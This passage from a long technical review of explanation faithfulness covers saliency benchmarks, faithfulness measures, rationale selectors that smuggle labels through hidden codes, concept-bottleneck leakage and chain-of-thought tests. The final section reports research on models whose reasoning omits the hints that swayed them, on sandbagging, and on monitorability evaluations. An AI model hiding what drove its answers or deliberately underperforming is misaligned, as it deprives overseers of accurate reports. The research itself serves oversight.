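| Gradient | 66.75% | 67.63% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% | 70.38% |
| Guided Backprop | 70.38% | 71.03% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09% | 63.25% |
| VarGrad | 10.41% | 53.38% |

In the removal test, the gradient, integrated gradients and Guided Backprop did worse than a random ranking. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better. Both compute gradients for 15 noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squared gradients, while VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients.

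The last column complicates this result. The pixels that VarGrad ranked highest were less useful for training than randomly selected pixels, while those that integrated gradients ranked highest were more useful. Hooker and colleagues put little weight on the keeping test because it separates most methods poorly. Still, the shape of the removed area probably explains part of the reversal. They observed that the two winning methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels. A network can often guess scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, which it cannot do when a whole object is missing.

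*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) supports this reading. It repeated ROAR on CIFAR-10's small images, where accuracy under integrated gradients and two other methods did not fall until 70% of the pixels were removed. The researchers suspected that methods with smooth maps had an advantage. When they smoothed their own method's maps, its results became similar to those of the leading methods. ROAR thus appears to give higher scores to compact maps as well as correct ones.

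The test also evaluates a new model instead of the one being explained. If a bank deletes income from its data and retrains, the new model may do just as well by using job title, even if the old model decided every case by income. Hooker and colleagues accept that accuracy may not fall until every copy of a piece of information is gone, which is why they remove pixels in stages. In this respect, ROAR tests whether an explanation is true to the data more than whether it is true to the model.

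### Planting a known flaw

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, deliberately trained models to rely on image features that were irrelevant to the task. In one experiment they pasted a hospital's tag onto the hand X-rays of every child in the youngest age group and trained a network to estimate bone age. To confirm that the network had learned to use the tag, they added it to X-rays that the network had placed in other groups. They counted a model as flawed if more than 85% of these moved to the youngest group, and as clean if fewer than 10% did. They also tested stripes and a blurred background, and repeated the experiments with knee X-rays and photos of dogs.

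For a flawed model and a tagged image, the ideal map highlights only the tag. The researchers measured how closely each method's map matched this ideal, on a scale where two random images score close to 0 and identical ones score 1. They did the same for a clean model, which ignored the tag.

| Method | Match with ideal map, flawed model | Match with the same map, clean model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
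| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when the model used it, but they also highlighted it to a fair degree when the model did not. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on it. Guided Backprop came closest to the ideal map for the flawed model, but it also highlighted the tag most strongly when the model did not use it. The scrambling test suggests that this is because a printed tag has sharp edges, which Guided Backprop tends to highlight regardless of what the model has learned. With the blurred background, every method performed poorly, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

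Flaws are harder to detect when nobody suspects the tag and the reviewer sees only untagged images. On these images, the maps from flawed and clean models had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for Guided Backprop. The maps did differ, but a reviewer rarely has a clean model for comparison, and no map can highlight a tag that isn't in the image. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods reliably reveals an unknown flaw. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different score for the same situation and concludes, more hopefully, that some explanations may be effective.

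The researchers also tried TCAV, which tests whether a concept chosen by the user, such as "hospital tag", affects a model's predictions. It detected the tag and the stripes when the user thought to test for them, with fewer false alarms than the maps, but it missed the blur. They also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 to 5. Only participants who had both TCAV's output and a warning about possible flaws rejected the flawed model, giving it a median rating of 2.

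These results help explain why LIME exposed the flaw in the newsgroup classifier. Anyone can see that the word "Posting" has nothing to do with religion. A map cannot give such an obvious clue when the flaw is that the model relies on a slightly blurred background.

### How often methods disagree

Someone with a single model and no planted flaw might run several explanation methods to see whether they agree, but they often don't. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed data scientists, and 84% said they came across disagreements between explanations in their daily work. According to Sarpong and Commey, the study compared six methods on four benchmarks and found median rank correlations below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Methods also disagree on newer models. In one example from *qZACH-ViT*, some methods highlighted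 a narrow area low in a medical scan, while others spread their attributions widely for the same prediction.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) summarises the study of data scientists as showing that practitioners cannot reliably resolve disagreements between explanations. Krishna and colleagues call for measures that would help practitioners recognise the more reliable explanation.

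Sarpong and Commey argue that disagreement between explanation methods means little when the methods compute different quantities. Integrated gradients and Shapley values, for example, can divide the same prediction differently without either being wrong. Agreement doesn't prove much either, since methods that share a baseline or an assumption can be wrong in the same way.

### Three measures and a reversal

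Many measures of faithfulness need only the model and the explanation. Shanklin and colleagues compare three of them. Let s(x) be the model's score for the result we want to explain.

Infidelity applies to attributions. We change the input in various ways, use the attributions to predict how much the score will fall, and average the squared errors:

infidelity = average of (predicted fall − actual fall)²

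The predicted fall is the sum of each feature's attribution times the amount by which we lowered the feature. Lower infidelity is better.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness apply to a selected set of features, such as the two with the highest attributions:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only the selected features)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without the selected features)

A low sufficiency value is good because it means the selected features alone keep the score high. A high comprehensiveness value is good because it means the score falls without those features.

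Shanklin and colleagues give an example with four yes-or-no features, all present in the input, and a score of 20. Removing one feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on which feature it is. With only two features present, the scores are:

| Features present | 1 and 2 | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 5 | 7 | 6 |

One explanation selects features 2 and 3, and another selects 3 and 4. Keeping only 2 and 3 lowers the score by 13, and keeping only 3 and 4 lowers it by 14, so the first explanation does better on sufficiency. Deleting 2 and 3 leaves features 1 and 4 and lowers the score by 15. Deleting 3 and 4 leaves features 1 and 2 and lowers it by 19, so the second explanation does better on comprehensiveness.

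The next table adds an explanation whose attributions equal the four single-feature effects. Its infidelity is 0 when we only remove one feature at a time.

| Attributions for features 1 to 4 | Top two | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

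Each measure ranks a different explanation first, and the explanation with perfect infidelity ranks last on the other two. The model in the example is fairly ordinary, since adding a feature never lowers its score. The measures disagree because the features interact. Removing feature 1 lowers the score the most when the other three are present, but features 1 and 2 by themselves raise it very little.

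The name "sufficiency" can mislead, because the score depends on the population as well as on the model and the explanation. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) defines it as the probability that other inputs with the stated property get the same prediction. In the loan example, everyone without a stable income is refused, so "no stable income" has a sufficiency of 1. If the four kinds of applicant are equally common, "missed payments" has a sufficiency of 0.5, because the bank approves half of the applicants who have them. But if half of all applicants have a stable income and no missed payments, and the other half have missed payments and no stable income, everyone with missed payments is refused and the sufficiency rises to 1. The same explanation of the same model may therefore pass in one population and fail in another.

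Dasgupta and colleagues pair this with consistency, the probability that inputs with the same explanation get the same prediction. They prove that SHAP is perfectly consistent and LIME is not. SHAP is consistent because it satisfies completeness. Its attributions and the average prediction add up to the model's output, so two inputs with the same attributions have the same output. This does not contradict the theorems of the previous section, because knowing the output at one input does not tell the reader how the output would change at another.

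### Choosing a measure for a refusal notice

Shanklin and colleagues argue that no one true measure exists to settle these reversals, because the measures test different claims. A list of words could mean "the prediction depends on these words" or "these words are enough for the prediction", and nothing in the list determines which. Comprehensiveness tests the first claim and sufficiency the second. The measures share the idea that a faithful explanation should make an accurate claim about the model, but that idea does not specify the claim.

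They support this by rewriting eight measures in a common form with three parts: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which model responses count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the comparisons into one number. Each measure defines a different quantity, so the measures would still disagree even if computed perfectly. The common form covers only tests that alter the input to a fixed model, so it does not include ROAR. Whoever uses a measure has to justify its parts by the explanation's purpose, any rules that govern the explanation, and the interests it serves.

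Their case study is the notice that a US lender must send to a refused applicant. The reasons in the notice must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", but the lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and the rules do not prescribe a method for choosing the reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a method that groups related features into factors, such as credit history, and uses Shapley values to divide the difference between the applicant's risk score and that of an approved reference profile among those factors. The notice then lists the factors with the largest shares.

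The purpose of the notice can help in choosing the reference profile. The Wells Fargo researchers illustrated their method with a strong profile at the favourable 75th percentile on every feature. Shanklin and colleagues think an applicant who only just qualifies is easier to justify as the reference, because that comparison shows refused applicants where they fell short of the standard. One of the two examples in the official guidance also compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score, although the other uses the average of all applicants.

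The right way to treat interactions is harder to settle. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant with four problems. A short credit history and high use of available credit together add 4 to the risk score, but neither adds anything without the other. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the file.

| Problem | Shapley share | Fall in risk if corrected alone |
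|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High credit use | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice that gives two reasons would list late payments and recent inquiries, although correcting either of the other problems would help more. If the credit use figure were a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. This counts against ranking by Shapley shares when the notice is meant to help people improve their applications or find mistakes.

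Ranking problems by the effect of correcting each one alone has the opposite weakness. If a model adds a penalty whenever at least one of two problems is present, an applicant with both gains nothing by correcting only one, so both problems score zero even though together they caused the penalty. Shanklin and colleagues leave the choice open. A lender could find both patterns by running the model with factors corrected singly and in pairs, but it would still have to decide which reasons to print.

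Lawmakers also wanted these notices to discourage discrimination by making lenders state the basis of their decisions. A well-chosen measure is not enough to achieve this. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of the research by Popoola and Sheppard (2026), reports that a provider can deliberately make a discriminatory model's explanations look harmless.

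## What happens when the prediction must depend on the explanation?

A provider can attach harmless-looking explanations to a discriminatory model because the model makes its predictions without them. This is harder with an explanation bottleneck, where the prediction is made from the explanation, so changing the explanation could change the prediction. However, the prediction can then use only what the explanation can express.

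Suppose a bank wants to predict who will repay a loan, and only applicants with both a stable income and savings do. The four combinations of income and savings are equally common. A network that reads the full account statements can get every case right. If a bottleneck passes on only whether an applicant has a stable income, accuracy is at most 75%, because nobody without a stable income repays but only half of the people with one do. Adding savings to the explanation would bring accuracy back to 100%, but a photograph or a long document may contain thousands of relevant facts.

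The designer therefore faces a dilemma. An explanation that the prediction does not depend on can be false even when the prediction is right. But if the prediction depends on the explanation alone, the model loses accuracy whenever the explanation leaves out something useful.

### Two kinds of faithfulness

*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two standards that researchers often treat as one. An explanation has explanatory faithfulness if it reflects how the model reaches its decision. It has causal faithfulness if the prediction also depends on the explanation. This requires, at a minimum, that the system produce the explanation before the prediction, so a post hoc explanation can be faithful only in the explanatory sense.

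A decision can also depend on an explanation that doesn't reveal the reasons for that decision. For example, one network could read the bank statements and write "blue" or "green", and a second could approve everyone marked "blue". The decision would depend entirely on the word, but a reader couldn't learn from it why an applicant was approved. Siegel and colleagues warn that a model might use ordinary language in a similar way, either by accident or because training rewards it, and they recommend measuring dependence and informativeness separately. When they tested language models that write explanations, putting the explanation before the answer made it more informative on one task and less informative on another, for all three model sizes.

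### Selecting first and predicting second

One way to make a prediction depend on its explanation is to base it only on the words given as the explanation. In 2016, Lei and colleagues proposed such a design for text, which *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) describes as a two-player game. A selector network reads the whole text and gives each word a probability of belonging to the explanation. The system then samples words using these probabilities, and a predictor network classifies the text from those words alone.

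The two networks train together. In the version that Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation*, use, they minimise

prediction error + λ₁ × |share of words selected − s| + λ₂ × number of switches

The prediction error is the usual cross-entropy, which is large when the predictor gives the correct label a low probability. The second term keeps the selection near a chosen share s of the text, because selecting the whole text would not explain the prediction. The third penalises each switch between selected and unselected words, which favours whole phrases. In a ten-word review with s = 0.2, selecting the third and fourth words adds a penalty of 2λ₂, while selecting the third and eighth adds 4λ₂.

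This design prevents unselected words from influencing the predictor directly, but it does not guarantee that the selector finds the right words. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts the smell rating from the text of a beer review. Good brands tend to both smell and taste good, so comments about taste also predict the smell rating. In their simplified calculation, the smell rating is favourable 90% of the time when the comment about smell is favourable, and 75.6% of the time when the comment about taste is. Training can get stuck on the taste comments, because once the predictor has learned to use them, selecting other words does little to improve its predictions. The explanation is then faithful, since the predictor does use taste, but the system is less accurate than it could be.

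A 2020 method called FRESH trains the parts separately. It scores the words with one model, keeps those above a threshold, and trains a new predictor on only those words.

### When the selection gives away the answer

A more serious problem arises because the selector has access to the whole review. Suppose that every review contains both a comma and a full stop, and that half the reviews are positive. The selector determines whether a review is positive, then passes on a full stop if it is and a comma if it is not. The predictor receives only that punctuation mark and is always right. Its prediction depends completely on the explanation, yet the explanation does not show why the review is positive or negative.

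Nothing in the training objective prevents this. The error term penalizes wrong predictions, and predictions made from a code between the two networks can be as accurate as the selector. The other terms limit how many words the selector picks and how scattered they are, but not what they mean. Liu and colleagues describe a selector that picks a hyphen in every negative review and never in a positive one. In *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025), most training runs ended with a similar code, in which the selector chose the first sentence of a document for one class and any other sentence for the other.

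In the punctuation example, every review contains a comma, so only the selector's choice of the comma reveals the label. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proposes a test for this problem, called EVAL-X. It trains a separate predictor on random selections of the input, so that the choice carries no information, and then gives that predictor the selections under test. The predictor can be no more than 50% accurate when shown only a comma, but it should still recognise a positive review when shown "smells wonderful".

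The paper applied the test to methods that train one network to select features for every input, and found that existing methods can encode the prediction in the choice of features. They can also leave out features that determine which other features matter. Suppose a tag at the top of each review shows whether the rating is for smell or taste. The selector can use the tag to find the sentence about that quality and pass on only that sentence. The predictor can then predict the rating without the tag, so the explanation omits it, even though changing the tag could change the prediction.

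The paper's remedy, REAL-X, trains the selector with a predictor that has learned from random selections. A private code doesn't help the selector, because this predictor has never learned one. On handwritten digits and chest X-rays, REAL-X's selections led to better predictions under EVAL-X than those of the earlier methods. Radiologists who ranked explanations for enlarged hearts also preferred REAL-X's.

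Other remedies add a component that sees more than the selection. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) lists several, including 3PLAYER and DAR. 3PLAYER trains an extra predictor on the unselected words. This predictor should do badly if the selection has captured the evidence, but with the punctuation code it would do well, because the whole review apart from one mark is still there. DAR uses a module trained on the full text to keep the selection in line with the original. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) reports that, among the earlier methods, making the selector and predictor share the network that reads the text gave the strongest improvement. It also cites work from 2022 arguing that the problem is more complex than researchers had thought and that some of these methods are not guaranteed to prevent it.

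Liu and colleagues penalise any information about the label that remains in the unselected text once the selection is known. Their method's F1 score, which measures overlap with the passages people marked as relevant, was up to 13.7% better than that of earlier methods. This is encouraging, because a punctuation code would score badly on this measure. But overlap with human choices tests plausibility, and a selector could still signal the label by choosing between two sensible phrases.

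A developer can also screen for known codes. *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* divided each document into tenths and rejected any version of the model whose selections for the two classes differed by more than 20% in any tenth. This check catches a code based on position but not one based on punctuation.

### Concept bottlenecks

Highlighted words suit text better than images, where a list of pixels rarely amounts to a reason. A concept bottleneck model passes on judgments that a person can name, such as "has a red wing" for a photo of a bird. One network turns the input x into values for a fixed list of concepts c, and a second part, often linear, computes the label y from those values:

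x → c → y

The loan system that reads account statements and reports only A (stable income) and B (no missed payments) has this form. Training needs correct labels for both the concepts and the final answer. One loss pushes the reported concepts towards their labels, and another pushes the prediction towards the right answer.

The design is attractive partly because a person can correct a concept and see the prediction change. How much accuracy the model loses depends on which concepts are listed. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that the chosen concepts set a limit that no change of architecture can remove. If the label depends on something the list omits, as repayment depended on savings, a model that uses only the listed concepts cannot take it into account.

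Designers have tried to recover the lost accuracy by letting more information reach the final step. Concept embedding models represent each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single number. Other models add a bypass, a direct connection from the input to the final step. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that restricting these models to the bottleneck can make them substantially less accurate, which suggests that much of their accuracy depended on the bypass.

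A self-explaining network keeps the concepts but lets their weights vary from one input to the next:

score = θ₀ + θ_A(x) × A + θ_B(x) × B

The explanation consists of the concepts and their weights for this input. Training penalises weights that change quickly between similar inputs, so that the weights behave like local slopes. The loan model fits this form with θ₀ = 0.2, θ_A = 0.4 + 0.2B and θ_B = 0.1. It fits equally well with the same θ₀, θ_A = 0.4 and θ_B = 0.1 + 0.2A. For the applicant with both qualities, the weights for income and payment history are 0.6 and 0.1 in the first version, and 0.4 and 0.3 in the second. With θ₀, both versions add up to the correct score of 0.9, so making the prediction depend on the explanation does not determine which explanation is right. The weights also come from a network that reads the whole input, so they can carry information that the concepts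 do not.

Madsen and colleagues describe a related weakness in neural module networks, which answer a question by assembling a short program from parts with names such as "find" and "filter". The program is readable and the answer depends on it. But each part is a black box, and there is little guarantee that it does what its name suggests.

### Information that leaks through

Concept bottlenecks have their own version of the punctuation code, which researchers call leakage. It arises most easily when the concept layer reports a number between 0 and 1 instead of a plain yes or no. In the savings example, a network trained for accuracy might report these values for "stable income":

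| Stable income | Savings | Repays | Reported value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 0 |
| No | Yes | No | 0 |
| Yes | No | No | 0.8 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.9 |

If we round the values, every judgment about income is correct. But the final step can predict repayment perfectly with a threshold of 0.85, because the difference between 0.8 and 0.9 indicates who has savings. Someone reading the explanation sees a confident "stable income" in both cases and has no reason to think savings played a part.

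*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the model's accuracy minus the best accuracy possible from the true concepts. Here that is 100% − 75%, or 25 percentage points. Another approach uses information theory to measure leakage in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The true income status carries 0.31 bits of information about repayment and the reported value carries 0.81, so half a bit has leaked. This extra information about the outcome is called task leakage. In inter-concept leakage, the reported values of two concepts carry more information about each other than their true values do.

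Leakage also spoils corrections. If a clerk replaces 0.8 and 0.9 with the true value, 1, the final step can no longer distinguish savers from non-savers, and accuracy falls to 75%. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by comparing a model's accuracy on its own concept values with its accuracy on the true ones. A second test retrains the model after shuffling the concept labels among the training examples. The shuffled labels contain no information about the input or the answer, so a model that still predicts well must be passing information through the concept layer in some other way. LF-CBM, a widely used type, leaked strongly in these tests because its final step predicts the answer from continuous concept values. The paper's own model, which learns how concepts depend on each other, showed no sign of leakage.

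*Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied the information measures to four architectures, with one training run each:

| Architecture | Task leakage | Inter-concept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| ProbCBM | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| ECBM | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The two architectures with richer concept representations, one using embeddings and the other probability distributions (ProbCBM), leaked about twice as much task information as the standard one. ECBM's leakage score is almost perfect because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, so the concepts carry no hidden information about the label. A low leakage score therefore means little unless someone has also checked that the prediction depends on the concepts.

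The simplest remedy is to round each concept to 0 or 1 before passing it to the final step. In the savings example, this stops the leak and returns accuracy to 75%. A network with several concepts could still leak information by reporting some of them wrongly, but this would show up as errors in the concepts. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* treats rounding as an improvised solution and uses a principle from information theory instead. The part of the network that represents a concept should contain all the information about that concept (sufficiency) and nothing else (minimality). Ordinary training encourages only sufficiency. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* restricts which concepts may affect each other and which may affect the answer, and its experiments support the idea that this reduces leakage.

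None of these remedies can keep the accuracy that came from the leak. To regain it without leakage, a designer has to identify the leaked information and add it to the list of concepts.

### A language model with a concept layer

Most of this work uses small classifiers with short lists of concepts. In August 2026, researchers at the company Guide Labs reported a much larger attempt. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, present Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters and 33,732 labelled concepts. (The first author also led the 2024 paper that discusses neural module networks.)

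They define an explanation as faithful if it meets two conditions. The first, agreement, requires the explanation to predict what happens when someone intervenes on the model:

|observed change − predicted change| ≤ ξ

where ξ is a stated tolerance. The second, validity, requires that training has prepared the model for the intervention. We can apply both to the refused applicant in the original loan model, who scores 0.2, with attributions of 0.4 for income and 0.1 for payment history. Changing either feature alone has exactly the predicted effect. Changing both should add 0.5 but adds 0.7, so agreement holds only if the tolerance is at least 0.2. If no one in the training data had a stable income and missed payments, changing income alone would also fail the validity condition, because the model would be responding to a kind of applicant it had never encountered.

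This definition makes faithfulness relative to a list of interventions and a tolerance, both of which users can inspect. It does not require the prediction to depend on the explanation. Madsen and colleagues add three requirements for what they call inherent interpretability: the explained quantities must take part in the computation, their descriptions must be accurate, and the quantities together must account for a stated share of the prediction. They class leakage as a failure of description. If a concept labelled "sports" also encodes gender, the model may respond exactly as predicted when someone edits the concept, but the label is misleading about what was edited.

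The team obtained labels by having a language model tag 44 million passages, grouping the tags into concepts, and training an annotator to label the whole training text. They also had nine people check whether the concepts were recognisable by looking at the words most typical of each of 100 concepts. These people judged the words to form a recognisable idea in 55% of their responses and found them incoherent in 17%.

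Steerling-8B starts from blank positions and fills in the words. Just before it chooses a word, a concept layer splits the network's activations h into three parts:

h = known concepts + unknown concepts + residual

The known concepts are the labelled ones. The unknown concepts are 101,196 other patterns that the model learns on its own, and the residual is whatever remains. Because the final step is linear, each candidate word's score is the sum of the contributions from these three parts. Suppose a word scores 5, with 2 from known concepts, 2.4 from unknown concepts and 0.6 from the residual. If one known concept contributed 0.5 to that score, removing it lowers the score to exactly 4.5, provided everything else stays fixed.

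The three parts would add up to h even if the concepts were random, because the residual is defined as h minus the other two. The layer therefore doesn't restrict what the final step receives, and the evidence for the concepts has to come from how small the residual is and what happens when someone edits the concepts. To push the model to rely on the concepts, the training randomly drops part of the residual. It also randomly replaces predicted concepts with the correct labels, which gives the model less opportunity to use the concept values to carry other information.

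In the finished base model, the known and unknown concepts together supplied 87.6% of the total size of the contributions, but this figure does not separate out the share from concepts with human labels. None of the paper's four interpretability measures tests directly for leakage. One tracks overlap between the known and unknown concepts, and it rose from 1.55 to 2.86 when the team trained the model to follow instructions.

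An early version also shows why the validity condition matters. The researchers tried to steer the model by adding a concept's direction to the model's activations. For about a third of the concepts, the concept layer did not detect the addition at any strength, because training had not included such additions. After the researchers included them, the average score for expressing the chosen concept rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2.

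### What the concept layer costs

The paper compares Steerling-8B with older open models of similar size. The averages cover seven benchmarks for the base models and six for the versions trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Base model | Instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
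| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Madsen and colleagues describe the base model as within about 10% of its peers on average. That is roughly right, but the best peer is almost 16 points ahead, and the gap to the stronger models is wider after instruction training. The table can't show how much of the gap is due to interpretability, because the other models used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training, as well as different data.

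A fairer comparison is between models that differ only in the concept layer. The team trained such pairs at several sizes and concluded that the layer reduces performance by a small amount that does not grow with scale. One reason to expect this is that the list of concepts stays the same while the rest of the network grows, so the layer's share of the parameters falls from 89% in the smallest model to about 4% in Steerling-8B. The paper describes the evidence as covering three orders of magnitude of computation, but the planned training runs with and without the layer overlap only between about 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²² and has no counterpart without the layer. The result is promising, but the claim about large models is an extrapolation.

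All these models keep the residual. When the researchers removed it from a test model of about 1.5 billion parameters, every prediction had to come from the known and unknown concepts. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, fell from about 36% to 31%. Random guessing scores 25%, so the model lost almost half of its advantage over chance. The researchers were unsure how the drop in accuracy would change in larger models and kept the residual.

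### How strict is the dilemma?

The dilemma is strict only when the prediction depends on the explanation completely or not at all. A correct prediction gives no assurance that the explanation is true if the prediction doesn't depend on it. When the prediction depends completely on the explanation and there is no leakage, the model cannot use anything the explanation leaves out. Steerling-8B is between these extremes, and the HellaSwag result suggests that a modest residual can recover a good deal of accuracy.

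But a high average share doesn't ensure that the explanation accounts for a particular decision. Suppose a bank approves loans at 0.5, and a model of this kind gives an applicant 0.45 from named concepts and 0.06 from the residual. The concepts supply 88% of the score, but the applicant crosses the threshold only because of the residual. The bank would need to know how much the residual contributed to this score and whether the decision would be the same without it. Steerling-8B can report the contribution, but checking the decision requires running the model again with the residual removed. By the paper's validity condition, that run is informative only if training has prepared the model to work without the residual.

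Designers can also reduce the loss of accuracy by letting the explanation use more concepts. In the savings example, the bank lost 25 percentage points of accuracy with a list of one concept and none with a list of two. That is consistent with Rudin's view that accuracy and interpretability need not conflict, at least where a few named facts are enough. For open-ended text, Steerling-8B uses more than 130,000 concepts, three quarters of them without labels from the training data, and it still has a residual. It limits each word to at most 160 active concepts to keep the explanations manageable. A paragraph of 100 words could still involve thousands of contributions, so using more concepts to preserve accuracy also makes the explanation take longer to read.

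## Do language models rely on the reasons they write?

Nearly all language models can give reasons in ordinary sentences, though few have a concept layer like Steerling-8B's. Many now write reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The answer may depend on these steps, but the model still has access to the question when it answers, so it doesn't have to use them.

### Before or after the answer

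A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing each from the prompt and the tokens it has already written. Suppose a bank asks a model to assess a loan application, and it writes "Refuse. The applicant has no stable income." The model chose "Refuse" before it wrote the sentence about income, so that sentence cannot have influenced the choice. The reason might still be accurate, in which case it would have what Siegel and colleagues call explanatory faithfulness, but not causal faithfulness.

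If the model writes the reason first, the words "no stable income" become part of the input from which it computes "Refuse". But the application is also part of that input, so the model could base its decision on the application alone, just as a model with a bypass around its concept layer can compute its output without using the concepts.

Models need to write out their working when a problem is hard enough. Each step of computation can take a model only so far, a limit that researchers call depth (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). To get further, the model writes down an intermediate result and uses it as input for the next step. A model that can multiply 23 by 14 in a single step probably still needs to write out intermediate results to multiply two twelve-digit numbers. The same model may therefore depend on its written reasoning for one question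 and not for another. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of reasoning models, similarly notes in its review of earlier work that a model's faithfulness varies with the task and the structure of the reasoning.

### Planting a hint

Researchers can test written reasons by adding a hint to the question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

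*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) used hidden cues of this kind and found that models' explanations could omit the cue that had swayed the answer. Chua and Evans (2025) repeated the test on three reasoning models, QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1. According to *Lie to Me*, these were substantially more faithful than non-reasoning models, but the test used only users' opinions as hints and only questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) reported that reasoning models "don't always say what they think". Both findings can be true, since a model may mention hints more often than its predecessors and still leave many out. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions with no planted hint.

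It is tempting to conclude that a model that hides a hint has written its reasoning for show. That doesn't follow. Suppose the bank's model assesses one application 100 times under each of these conditions:

| Note from the branch manager favouring approval | Written reasoning | Approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | The model's own | 30 |
| Present | The model's own, which never mentions the note | 70 |
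| Present | The same, with "stable income" changed to "no stable income" | 10 |

The note produced 40 extra approvals and the reasoning never mentions it, so the model fails the hint test. But changing one phrase of the reasoning removes 60 approvals, so the decision depends heavily on what the model wrote. Perhaps the note led the model to stress the applicant's income and leave out the missed payments, and those reasons then led to approval. Someone reading the reasoning would see steps that contributed to the decision but wouldn't learn why the model picked them.

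Nor should we expect all 70 approvals to mention the note. If the note never turns an approval into a refusal, 30 of the 70 would have happened anyway, and only 40, or 57%, were due to it. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, use this ratio in scoring OpenAI's tests:

share of answers due to the hint = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Here p₁ is the rate of the hinted behaviour with the hint and p₀ is the rate without it. Each is estimated from only 30 runs. If the true rate is 50% in both conditions, the two estimates will typically differ by about 13 percentage points by chance, so roughly half of all hints that do nothing will seem to have a positive effect. OpenAI's earlier method kept all of these cases, so it could count the model not mentioning a hint that had no effect as a failure to disclose it.

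Keeping only the large effects doesn't fully solve this, because chance exaggerated the effect in some of the cases that pass. Guan and colleagues now use 60% of the runs to decide whether the hint had an effect, requiring an estimate of more than 1.96 standard errors, and calculate the score from the other 40%.

The correction changed one of the researchers' own results, from a test of sandbagging, where a model deliberately gives wrong answers. Late in a training run, the hints had mostly stopped working and many of the wrong answers were ordinary mistakes, so the written reasoning had seemed to become less revealing. From about training step 600 onwards, fewer than 10% of the problems qualify under the new method, and the researchers consider those scores too unreliable to report.

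The same difficulty affects hint tests in general. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* argues that they depend on models following planted cues, which strong models are less and less likely to do. If the cue does not change the answer, the test has nothing to measure. The paper quotes Anthropic's 2025 documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company said it had no viable dedicated test of whether the model's reasoning was faithful.

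### Editing the reasoning

A more direct way to test whether a model relies on its written reasoning is to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it and paraphrased it.

Suppose a model multiplies 23 by 14 by writing 23 × 10 = 230, then 23 × 4 = 92, then 230 + 92 = 322. Each edit tests something different:

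- **Cutting it short.** We stop the model after 230 and ask for the answer. If it still gives 322, it did not need the remaining steps in writing.
- **Inserting a mistake.** We change 92 to 96 and let the model finish. A model that relies on the written numbers will answer 326, while one that has worked out the product separately may answer 322.
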